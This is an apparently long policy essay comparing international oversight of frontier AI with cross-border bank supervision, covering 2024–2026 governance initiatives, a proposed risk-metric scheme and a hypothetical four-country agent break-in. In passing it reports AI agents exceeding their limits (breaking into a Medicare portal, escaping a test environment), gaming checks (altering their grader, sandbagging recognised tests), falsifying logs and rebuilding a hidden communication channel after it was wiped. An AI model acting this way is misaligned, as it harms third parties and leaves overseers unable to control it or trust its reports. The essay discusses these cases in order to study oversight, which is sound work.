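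Bank examiners can also stay when a bank wants them to leave. Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators in by agreement and could presumably decline to renew it after a damaging report, although that would look bad. The New York clearing house, which *Who Can Say No?* takes as a model for such contracts, had more power over its members, because a bank that refused an examination could lose access to the system it used to make payments. An AI developer that sends its evaluators away loses their endorsement but can still train and sell its models.

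## 2024 to 2026: Attempts to build an international AI body

When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, no international agreement required the company to warn Australia. Governments had two voluntary arrangements for frontier AI: a network of testing institutes, and a safety questionnaire that the G7, a group of seven large democracies, invites developers to answer. During 2026, the developers themselves, the United Nations, China, and a group led by Finland and Norway all proposed going further. By early December, none of these efforts had produced a body that could inspect a developer or stop a model.

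### The network of AI safety institutes

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the European Union agreed that their AI safety institutes would share good practice and test data, and work towards compatible safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco that November. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

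The members' main joint work has been testing models. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download. In 2025 a larger group tested models in ten languages and then moved on to AI agents. One aim was to learn whether institutes get the same result from the same test, and small differences in method turned out to affect the results.

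Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. If an institute in Tokyo gave it one attempt per task, the institute would report a success rate of about 20 percent. If an institute in London gave it ten attempts and counted the task as solved if any of them worked, it would report about 89 percent. Both figures would be correct, but a rule against releasing models that score above 50 percent would block the model in London and allow it in Tokyo. An international body could not enforce a limit on dangerous abilities until its members had agreed on test details such as the number of attempts.

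Membership in the network creates no legal duties. Each institute decides what to test and publish, and the network cannot make a developer hand over a model. The American institute, CAISI, relies on agreements with developers. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The EU's AI Office can legally demand access, but that power comes from the AI Act, not the network.

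In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new name fits the work fairly well, since the members compare ways of measuring models and do not decide which models are safe enough to release.

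### The G7 questionnaire

The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through talks known as the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets economic standards, opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers describe how they identify risks, test models and protect them from theft, among other things, and the OECD publishes their answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

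Developers can decline to take part in the G7 framework, and those that take part only have to answer a questionnaire. The Basel Committee's reviews of its members also start with a questionnaire, but foreign experts then check the answers and grade the result, a step the G7 framework lacks.

The published answers still let a host regulator read in one place what a developer says it does, and in the United States the FTC could perhaps treat a false answer as a deceptive business practice. Brookings reports that the framework's 2026 update draws on additional sources of data, and that officials are encouraging countries to adopt the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. A shared classification would help because countries that define an incident differently cannot usefully compare their totals.

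### The developers at Evian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit at Evian in France, heads of government had a private lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also attended. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), which draws on anonymous accounts and an OpenAI press briefing, reports that the executives proposed a US-led coalition, excluding China, to set rules for AI. Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models, on trade in chips, and against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

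Altman called for an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and give countries a place to cooperate. The Basel Committee does similar work for banks. Amodei's version is more like a security alliance, and PYMNTS compares it to "a kind of NATO for AI".

Days before other leaders considered joining a coalition led by the United States, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. This showed that the United States could withdraw the main benefit of joining, access to American models, without consulting the other members. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards, but Canada and several European countries were already trying to depend less on American technology.

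Excluding China would also leave its developers outside the rules. Anyone can download the best Chinese models, and Brookings notes that some firms are turning to them where American ones are harder to get or more expensive. A coalition that restricted access to American models might make firms switch faster.

### What Hassabis, Altman and Amodei wanted from Washington

By mid-July, all three executives had published their plans for independent testing and a single American-led body. As Constantin describes the plans, that body would also certify developers and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

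They differed over how much power the American government should have. Hassabis preferred a body funded by the industry, while Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases. As OpenAI described it, Altman's forum at Evian would test and analyse models but would not decide which ones developers could sell.

The choice between a federal agency and an industry body also matters to other countries. Unlike an industry body, a federal agency would not depend on developers for money, but foreign regulators would have to trust a government that may care more about American security and exports than about harm abroad. Officials from countries such as Brazil or Australia would have no vote in either body. The plans therefore resemble the banking arrangement in which a home regulator supervises the whole firm, but they lack the college through which host regulators can question the home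 regulator's findings.

The executives would clearly benefit from facing one set of rules and from keeping Chinese competitors out. But outside tests could delay their own products, so self-interest does not explain everything they asked for. Many of their staff want governments to go further. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement urging the American government to back an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories argue that no company or country can slow down alone.

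### The UN dialogue

The United Nations invited everyone to its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Finlay's *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), 170 countries took part. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the dialogue's main subject as the growing technological lead of the United States and China over nearly everyone else.

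That focus reflects what governments asked for. In consultations before the meeting, they ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while nearly every other group, including companies and researchers, ranked safety first. A government with no frontier developer and few computer scientists may reasonably worry more about being left behind than about a model it will never supervise. But an organisation serving 170 governments will probably spend much of its time on capacity building, because most of them want it.

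A 40-member scientific panel advises the dialogue. Days before the Geneva meeting, the panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. Writing together, Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, point out that the scientists and the diplomats have no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal link before the dialogue meets again in May 2027. They also propose a common baseline drawn from existing standards and a fund to help poorer countries attend.

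These steps would require few resources and do no harm, but they would not give the UN any power over developers. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. At a Brookings discussion in late July, one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions.

### China's organisation

China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

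Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. They say China wants to help others develop their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap", and they contrast this approach with an exclusive club of rich countries. The offer has some substance because Chinese developers have released many strong models that poorer countries can run and adapt themselves. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought these releases had done more for other countries than China's diplomacy had.

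Participants were less impressed by the organisation. It had attracted few high-level signatories, few African countries and no Western ones, and some participants thought it was more for show than a set of commitments. These were mostly Western observers of a Chinese project, but nothing China has announced suggests that the organisation would inspect models. China does regulate AI at home, and its law covers several risks described in international scientific reports. Participants disagreed on whether China's leaders would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing clear evidence of much more powerful AI.

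### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint appeal with three requests (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks.
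2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds of capability.

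The wording is cautious on the most important points. Companies cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors, so the first request depends on laws, but the text includes no request for governments to pass them. The third request is only for UN members to explore an institution, and it leaves the institution's powers, budget and voting rules open.

The leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed the call when it was published. Nine of those countries were outside Europe, including Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Anthony Albanese signed for Australia, about two days after his office had learned of the Medicare breach. The total had reached 26 countries by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The latest published count, from mid-October, is "more than 30".

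The United States and China, home to the leading developers, were not among the signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists Britain, Japan and India among the AI powers that had not signed on 22 September. Although Britain did not sign, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

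### The argument over a global overseer

Supporters of a new institution point out that frontier models affect countries that have no say in how developers build them. A body with its own testers could give all these countries the same findings at the same time. It could also help governments that will never be able to afford a testing institute. Many of them had asked for something similar a year earlier, in an appeal for international "red lines" that AI must not cross. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* lists the appeal's three pillars as clear prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee both. The appeal's supporters wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, but governments were still far from one in early December.

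The third request in the Finnish and Norwegian call shows why verification is hard to leave out. Suppose states agree to meet whenever a model can carry out AI research without human help. The developer will know months before the public that its model can do this. Unless someone outside the company can see the test results, states will meet only once the developer chooses to tell them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. American officials argue that heavy regulation would hold back a valuable technology, and that sovereign countries should make these decisions for themselves. They also want to stay ahead of China, which would have a voice in any UN body. *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion article in Arab News,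 argues that the United States has a stable policy of supporting multilateral cooperation only when it leaves the country free to act.

The American position has support abroad. In June, 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The statement came from a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica that month and signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September. They evidently saw no contradiction between wanting American technology and wanting it checked. According to Brookings, many Pax Silica members also wanted assurances of continued access to American frontier models. That gives them a reason not to press Washington too hard.

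Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) supports the call's first two requests but doubts the third. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* argues that too few institutions can test frontier AI independently, and that a global body would not fix this. Its proposed model is the internet, which has no central authority. One organisation develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names, and regional registries hand out the numbers that identify networks.

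Komaitis's best example is internet security. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet, and nobody coordinated the response. Countries, companies and universities then set up their own emergency teams, and in 1990 some of these teams formed a forum to exchange information. Engineers did not create a global security authority. Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop in the same way, with local expertise and comparable methods. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a fault involving a local language that a tester in California would miss.

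The comparison supports building more institutes, and the tests in ten languages are a modest example of what they can do. It is a weaker argument against a central body, because a university that learned of a flaw after 1988 could repair its own computers, while an institute in Nairobi that finds a fault in an American model has to persuade the developer to repair it. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and he asks for accredited institutes with controlled access to models. Someone would have to accredit the institutes and negotiate their access, and a small international body could do both without supervising anyone.

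### The Paris declaration

French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments are not among the signatories.

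Governments were still adding names to the Paris call and editing its text as they published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six governments, and Britain and Japan are not among them. It describes transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also includes verification.

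The declaration has three parts. In the first, the signatories say they will work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish their less sensitive findings in a standard format. In the second, developers promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and have a way to shut down models under their control. The third covers early warnings about serious incidents.

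The promise on shutdowns explicitly covers training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act generally does not, so it would have applied to the agent that entered the Medicare portal. The part on warnings is much weaker, as the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and will explore whether a mechanism for this would help. If a similar breach had happened the next day, OpenAI would still have had no clear duty to tell the victim's government.

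Developers also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. This adds little for an American company at home, because the federal government has set no binding safety standards for frontier models. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak. That criticism is fair, though two of the three leading American developers made public promises that their own government had not asked for.

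Smaller agreements followed within a week. Britain and Norway said their AI institutes would share testing methods and knowledge of advanced systems, though the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that this creates no legal obligations. The United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain still plans to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

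### Who was in the room in 1974

The Basel Committee began with the Group of Ten countries, Switzerland and Luxembourg. Its first members included the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and France, where most of the large international banks had their headquarters. Most countries had no seat, which was unfair to them, but the committee could agree on a rule and expect its members to apply it to nearly all the important international banks. Other countries later adopted its standards because their banks wanted to do business with banks in member countries.

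Membership of the AI initiatives of 2026 looks very different.

| Initiative | United States | China | What it asks of members or signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Member | Not a founding member | Joint tests and shared methods, all voluntary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | Founder | Cooperation on developing AI |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | No | No | Nothing binding |
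| Paris declaration | No | No | Political promises, including some from developers |
| Pax Silica | Founder | No | Cooperation on supply chains |

Neither of the main home countries of AI developers belongs to the groups that want the most oversight. The United States belongs to the network, but the network does not supervise developers. The Basel Committee has always included American and British regulators, so its history is little guide to how a group without the main home countries would fare.

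Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind, though American-owned, has its headquarters in London. BCCI's history suggests that where a firm is managed matters at least as much as where its owner is registered. British officials can question DeepMind's leaders in person more easily than those of any other government that signed in Paris.

The G20 would solve the membership problem, since the United States and China both belong to it. It created the FSB in 2009, within months of the worst of the financial crisis. But G20 members decide by consensus, so either country could block a body with real powers. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve anything substantive in September unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues, such as reporting AI risks to the financial system or responding to incidents involving downloadable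 models.

### What hosts could do with access to their markets

A body without the main home countries could still set conditions for selling AI to its members. Whether a developer would accept them depends on how well the members coordinate. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, including 1 from each of 30 member countries, and a thorough outside test costs it 4.

| What the member countries require | Cost to the developer | Income at stake | Likely response |
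|---|---|---|---|
| One country requires a test | 4 | 1 | Leaves that country |
| Each of the 30 requires its own test | 120 | 30 | Leaves all of them |
| All 30 accept the result of one test | 4 | 30 | Takes the test |
| All 30 also require a long delay before release anywhere | 40 | 30 | Leaves all of them |

The members gain bargaining power by accepting one another's results, because this lowers the developer's costs and raises the amount it could lose. The last row shows the limit of this power. The members can probably get tests, documents and prompt incident reports, but not a change that costs the developer more than the members' business is worth to it.

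They could build on existing European powers. The European Commission's president signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, and the AI Office can already demand documents and order a model off the EU market. European law also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. If Australia, Canada and Kenya signed such agreements, the AI Office could do much of the testing, and the three countries could use its findings when setting their own conditions. Membership rules could also require a developer to warn any member whose systems its models had entered, which would fill the gap that the Medicare breach exposed.

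Some developers would be easy to supervise. Cohere is based in Canada, Mistral AI in France and Black Forest Labs in Germany, and all three companies signed the Paris declaration. Regulators could try out joint inspections on them. But if the rules applied in practice only to these smaller companies, members would burden their own industry while larger American and Chinese competitors escaped, and political support would not last long.

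Leaving a market also hurts its customers. Hospitals and businesses in the member countries would lose the most capable models and would quickly complain to their governments. The American government can apply the same pressure by blocking foreign access to models, as it did with Anthropic's in June. It could also retaliate with tariffs, which President Trump has threatened over European action against American technology companies.

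Market access gives members the least influence over models that nobody is selling. They could require a developer to report on its internal agents before selling its public ones, but they would have trouble checking the reports without inspecting the developer's offices in California. A developer that makes its model free to download, as many Chinese companies do, may have no sales to lose. Members could forbid their own hospitals and banks to use such a model until someone had tested it, but they could not stop a criminal from running it.

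## Where the banking comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Bank supervisors have made many mistakes, but they have usually had strong tools. A bank needs a licence, measures its risks in money and must open its books to examiners. It also depends on a central bank, and its government may have to pay if the bank fails. AI regulators in some countries have some of these advantages, but none is available in every country.

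### A licence that regulators can withdraw

A bank that loses its licence can no longer take deposits, so even a polite letter from its supervisor matters. *Who Can Say No?* describes supervisors' powers as a ladder from a letter to the loss of the licence, with supervisors mostly using the lower rungs. This works only if banks believe that supervisors will use the stronger powers if needed. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one.

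In the United States, a developer needs no licence to train or sell a model. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce what Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. Europe's closest equivalent is the power to order a recall. *Article 93* of the AI Act also lets European Commission officials demand safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about risk to the whole Union. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recalls as an option for extreme cases.

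A recall is weaker than the loss of a banking licence, because the developer keeps the model and can use it internally or sell it elsewhere. *Beyond Training* considers twenty ways to control AI models while they run and concludes that a national regulator could use sixteen of them, including licences for particular uses and an off-switch. But the regulator would have no authority over anyone outside its territory.

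### Examiners with legal access

The EU comes close to meeting this condition too, because the AI Office can already demand documents and evaluate models. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to appoint independent experts to do evaluations, which would help because the office has so few staff.

Few other host countries have anything similar. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Many of the governments in the study have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

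The study also suggests that access depends on more than the wording of a law. Financial regulators in Britain, Israel, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have issued non-binding guidance on AI, yet banks have good reason to follow it because their regulators already supervise them and can raise the matter at the next meeting. AI regulators could build similar influence through regular contact with developers, but this would probably take years.

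### A central bank, and governments that share the losses

Banks rely on the central bank for emergency loans, and governments guarantee many bank deposits. Esho and colleagues explain that governments regulate banks partly to stop them from exploiting this protection. In the typical banking crisis, government support raised public debt by more than 20 percent of a year's economic output, so a finance ministry has a financial reason of its own to want good supervision.

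AI developers depend on computing power instead. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to 517 billion dollars in the eleven months to August 2026. The suppliers could cut off a reckless developer, but they are private companies that earn more when developers buy more. A government that controls chip exports can pressure foreign developers, though it may hesitate to hold back its own.

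No treasury automatically pays when an AI model harms people abroad, so the home government lacks one of the main reasons governments have for supervising banks. After a bank fails, a central bank can limit the damage by lending to healthy banks. Regulators have no comparable remedy if a dangerous AI system spreads, so they depend much more on preventing the harm.

### Mehta's common measure of risk

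A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. Auditors can check both figures, and regulators in different countries can compare the results. Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley tries to create something similar for AI in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

Mehta applies six features of Basel III and related reforms to AI. Riskier models would need more safeguards, as riskier loans need more capital, and the most important developers would face the strictest rules. Requirements would tighten when AI capabilities rose quickly across the industry. Developers would publish safety data and plan how to shut a model down, much as banks plan for their own failure. Regulators would employ staff who can check developers' claims.

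Three metrics determine how many safeguards, or "buffers", a model needs.

- **Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR)** estimates how much damage a model could do. It multiplies the computing used in training by two scores between 0 and 1. One compares the model's autonomy with that of the industry's most autonomous system, and the other compares its reach with that of the most widely used.
- **Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH)** counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find faults. An hour counts for less if the testers depend on the developer or have limited access.
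- **The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS)** measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely in hostile or unfamiliar situations.

Mehta gives an example with invented thresholds. A developer's internal research agent took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Its ECAR is therefore 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier begins. But the developer has disclosed only some of the tools the agent can use, so the regulator uses the highest plausible scores, 0.85 and 0.25. That raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the agent in the strictest tier. Giving systems higher scores when their developers withhold information is probably the best idea in the proposal.

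The agent then needs 1,000 weighted hours of testing. It has far fewer, although testers spent 1,680 hours on it.

| Testers | Hours worked | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

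Its robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The developer must isolate the agent from most of the network, stop it from changing software that other systems rely on, and give it no new users or tools until independent evaluators have examined it.

Most requirements would depend on measurements from the past few weeks or quarters. Some triggers would be immediate, for instance if a test showed a dangerous ability above a preset limit. An index of industry-wide progress would also prompt regulators to review everyone's requirements, but officials would make the final decision. Basel III treats lending booms in much the same way.

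### Measuring and gaming the metrics

These numbers are much harder to check than a bank's accounts. For example, OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside a restricted test environment in mid-2026, so their reach score would have been close to zero until they got out. Mehta proposes a small minimum score for highly capable models, but in a case like this the whole result would depend on that minimum.

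A model's relative scores can also change even if the model stays the same. If a competitor released a system with twice the reach of the current leader, the research agent's upper reach score would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Its ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier even though it was as dangerous as before. Regulators would have to keep adjusting the tiers to prevent this.

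Mehta considers gaming the most important structural weakness, and the banking record supports that view. In 1996, the Basel Committee first let banks use their own models to calculate capital for trading risks. Esho and colleagues report that the largest banks' average risk weights have declined steadily since risk weighting began. Much of the gap between banks' models and the standard formulas did not reflect real differences in risk. The committee did not agree on the output floor until 2017. Mehta would start with similar protections: standard tables for scoring models, publication of the developer's score next to the standard one, and outside audits.

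Developers could still look for easy improvements. The research agent is 412 weighted hours short, a gap the national institute could close in 412 hours with full access. The developer's own team would need about 1,370 hours, but a large company might still find it easier to assign its own staff, who could repeat tests the agent had already passed. Mehta would discount repeated tests, but someone would have to decide what counts as a repeat.

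AI systems can also game inspections themselves, a problem that bank supervisors never had. A loan is as risky during an inspection as it is afterwards, but Mehta cites research in which models recognised a test and deliberately did badly on it. According to *Who Can Say No?*, OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs.

Basel III's leverage ratio, a cruder protection that compares a bank's capital with its assets and ignores risk weights, would be worth copying. The AI equivalent would be a minimum set of safeguards based only on the amount of computing used in training. That amount is a poor guide to danger, but a developer could not reduce the required safeguards by arguing about scores.

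Mehta lists six other ways the system could fail. Industry might capture the regulator, or the government might use its access to spy on developers or coerce them. Compliance costs could favour large companies, some countries might stay out, and strict rules could drive research underground. Developers might also race to reach a milestone before the requirements rose. The warning about government abuse is the most unusual. Mehta's remedies for it include powers that expire unless legislators renew them and legal limits on how officials use the data.

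Mehta admits that the metrics could give false assurance, because they are estimates built on other estimates. A pilot would still be useful, because developers would have to write down their assumptions, which a regulator could then challenge. But a host regulator should not rely on a good score the way it would rely on a bank's capital ratio.

### Models with no home firm to supervise

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that people need to run it. Nobody can then recall all the copies, and *Who Can Say No?* points out that a supervisor no longer has a company to monitor from within. By contrast, regulators could close BCCI's offices when they finally agreed to act.

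Host regulators still have some influence over companies that offer a public model as a service. Many of the controls in *Beyond Training* would work on a cloud company in the regulator's own country, but not on someone who runs the model privately. The home regulator's best and perhaps only chance to prevent harm from a public model is before its release, so the division of duties between home and host regulators matters much less afterwards.

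### Harm in hours, discovery in months

Bank regulators have often had a weekend to respond to a crisis. The crises at Lehman Brothers, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse all peaked while markets were shut, which gave officials roughly 60 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. AI agents keep running through the weekend and can do serious damage in much less time. Even India's six-hour limit for reporting some AI-assisted cyberattacks could be too long.

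Discovering a problem, however, can take months. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Stopping the agents once was also not enough, because after OpenAI wiped a message board they were using to communicate, they built another within days of the tests restarting.

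The comparison with banking holds for slow discovery, since BCCI's fraud also went unnoticed for years. It is weaker on speed, because an AI agent can do harm faster than a bank can. Regulators cannot negotiate over who is in charge while an agent is running, and they need someone on duty at night with authority to act on incomplete evidence.

### Developers as strategic assets

Governments have always been tempted to favour their own banks. AI developers also matter to governments because their best models are useful to armies and intelligence agencies. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House put its director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force.

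This could make American supervision stricter, since an intelligence chief has good reason to worry about stolen models and cyberattacks. But officials would focus on dangers to the United States and might classify findings that foreign regulators needed. Bank supervisors also keep information secret, but rarely because a bank's weaknesses could help an enemy in war.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* cites the analyst Anton Leicht's view that international agreements cannot bind an American government that considers control of AI development strategically essential. That may be too pessimistic, since *Who Can Say No?* points out that even the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect their missile sites. But each side could see what it gained from that exchange, and a small host country has much less to offer the United States.

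### A break-in that involves four countries

A hypothetical incident shows how the four designs for international oversight might work under pressure. A developer in country A builds an agent and runs it in a data centre in country B. A medical supplier in country C uses the agent to look for hospitals that need new equipment. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the agent breaks into the computer system of a hospital in country D and damages its medication records.

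In the first hour, the hospital's night staff know that something is wrong with the records, but not that an AI agent is responsible. The developer's logs record what the agent did, but perhaps nobody is reading them. The supplier's office is closed, and traffic at the data centre looks ordinary. No regulator knows about the incident, so none can give an order, and the choice of design makes almost no difference. The hospital can protect itself only by disconnecting its system and going back to paper.

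*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, recommends that all participants agree in advance on a joint response to a data leak. This would help the developer and the supplier, but the plan would not include the hospital because it never chose to take part.

**The first day.** By Saturday evening, country D's cyber agency has traced the break-in to the data centre and is calling foreign officials.

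| Design | Who knows | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Home regulator with a college of hosts | A's regulator, and the other hosts if A tells them | A, for the whole service, if its law allows; B and C for the companies on their territory |
| Network with peer review | Every member that receives D's alert | A, B and C, each under its own law, with nobody in the lead |
| Certification of countries | The national regulators that D has reached | A, B and C; the standards could require each to have this power |
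| International inspection agency | The agency and the national regulators, if D reports to it | A, B and C, with the agency able to press them |

Country D can order its networks to block the agent, but it cannot turn the agent off. Country B could act fastest because the machines running the agent are there, although the developer might move the agent to another country. The inspection agency may know little about this agent, since its inspectors mainly watch the large data centres that train new models, and a single agent could run on a few chips.

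With a home regulator and a college, much depends on whether D is a member of the college, and a small country with few of the developer's customers might not be. Even the EU has had trouble getting prompt warnings. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

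In the third month, investigators have the developer's logs, assuming the agent did not alter them. They find a fault in the model and careless instructions from the supplier. Under the first design, country A's regulator writes the report and chooses how much to show the hosts. It can also order the developer to repair the model, if it has the legal power. In a network, each country sets its own restrictions. Peer reviewers could ask why A's regulator missed the fault, but a review on the FSB's timetable takes seven to twelve months.

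The certification organisation could start an audit of country A, and a bad result might eventually lead to trade restrictions. An international agency could give every member the same findings, which is its clearest advantage here. It might also notice if the same fault had caused smaller break-ins elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found no body in its twenty jurisdictions with the job of combining reports from different companies to spot such patterns.

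None of the designs specifies who pays. On the first day, the hospital itself pays for extra staff and repairs. Suppose the total cost reaches 12 million dollars and the supplier in country C has only 3 million. The hospital could also sue the developer, but it would probably have to do so in a foreign court and rely on evidence that the developer holds. If that claim failed, the hospital, its insurer or country D's taxpayers would bear at least 9 million.

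Product rules may not help much either. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products start in August 2028. They would probably not cover an agent that the hospital never bought. After Icesave failed, British savers got their money back in Britain while the governments argued over who should pay. The hospital in country D has no comparable fund to compensate it.

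### Six failures and the safeguards from banking

The home-regulator design appears most often in this table because it depends on other countries trusting a single authority. The other designs reduce that dependence but introduce new weaknesses.

| Failure | Design most exposed | Safeguard that banking found | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one responsible | Network with peer review, because no member leads | Regulators agree who supervises the whole firm before it opens abroad | A model with public weights may have no firm left to supervise |
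| Information withheld | Home regulator with a college, because it controls what hosts see | Regulators agree in advance what they will share | The home government may classify the evidence |
| Home neglect | Home regulator with a college, because much of the harm falls abroad | Hosts refuse entry or set conditions; the euro area shares one supervisor for its largest banks | Many hosts would struggle to do without the leading models |
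| Host ring-fencing | Home regulator with a college, once hosts stop trusting it | The parent bank places funds in important subsidiaries before a crisis | A local subsidiary may be unable to run the model without its parent |
| Compliance on paper | Certification of countries, because a certificate can rest on good laws and weak practice | Reviewers check whether authorities have the money and arrangements to act | Few officials can judge whether a model test was thorough |
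| Deadlock | International inspection agency, because it needs the leading countries' consent | The ECB can decide for the whole euro area, and elsewhere hosts keep powers to act alone | A host can block a service at home but cannot stop an agent running abroad |
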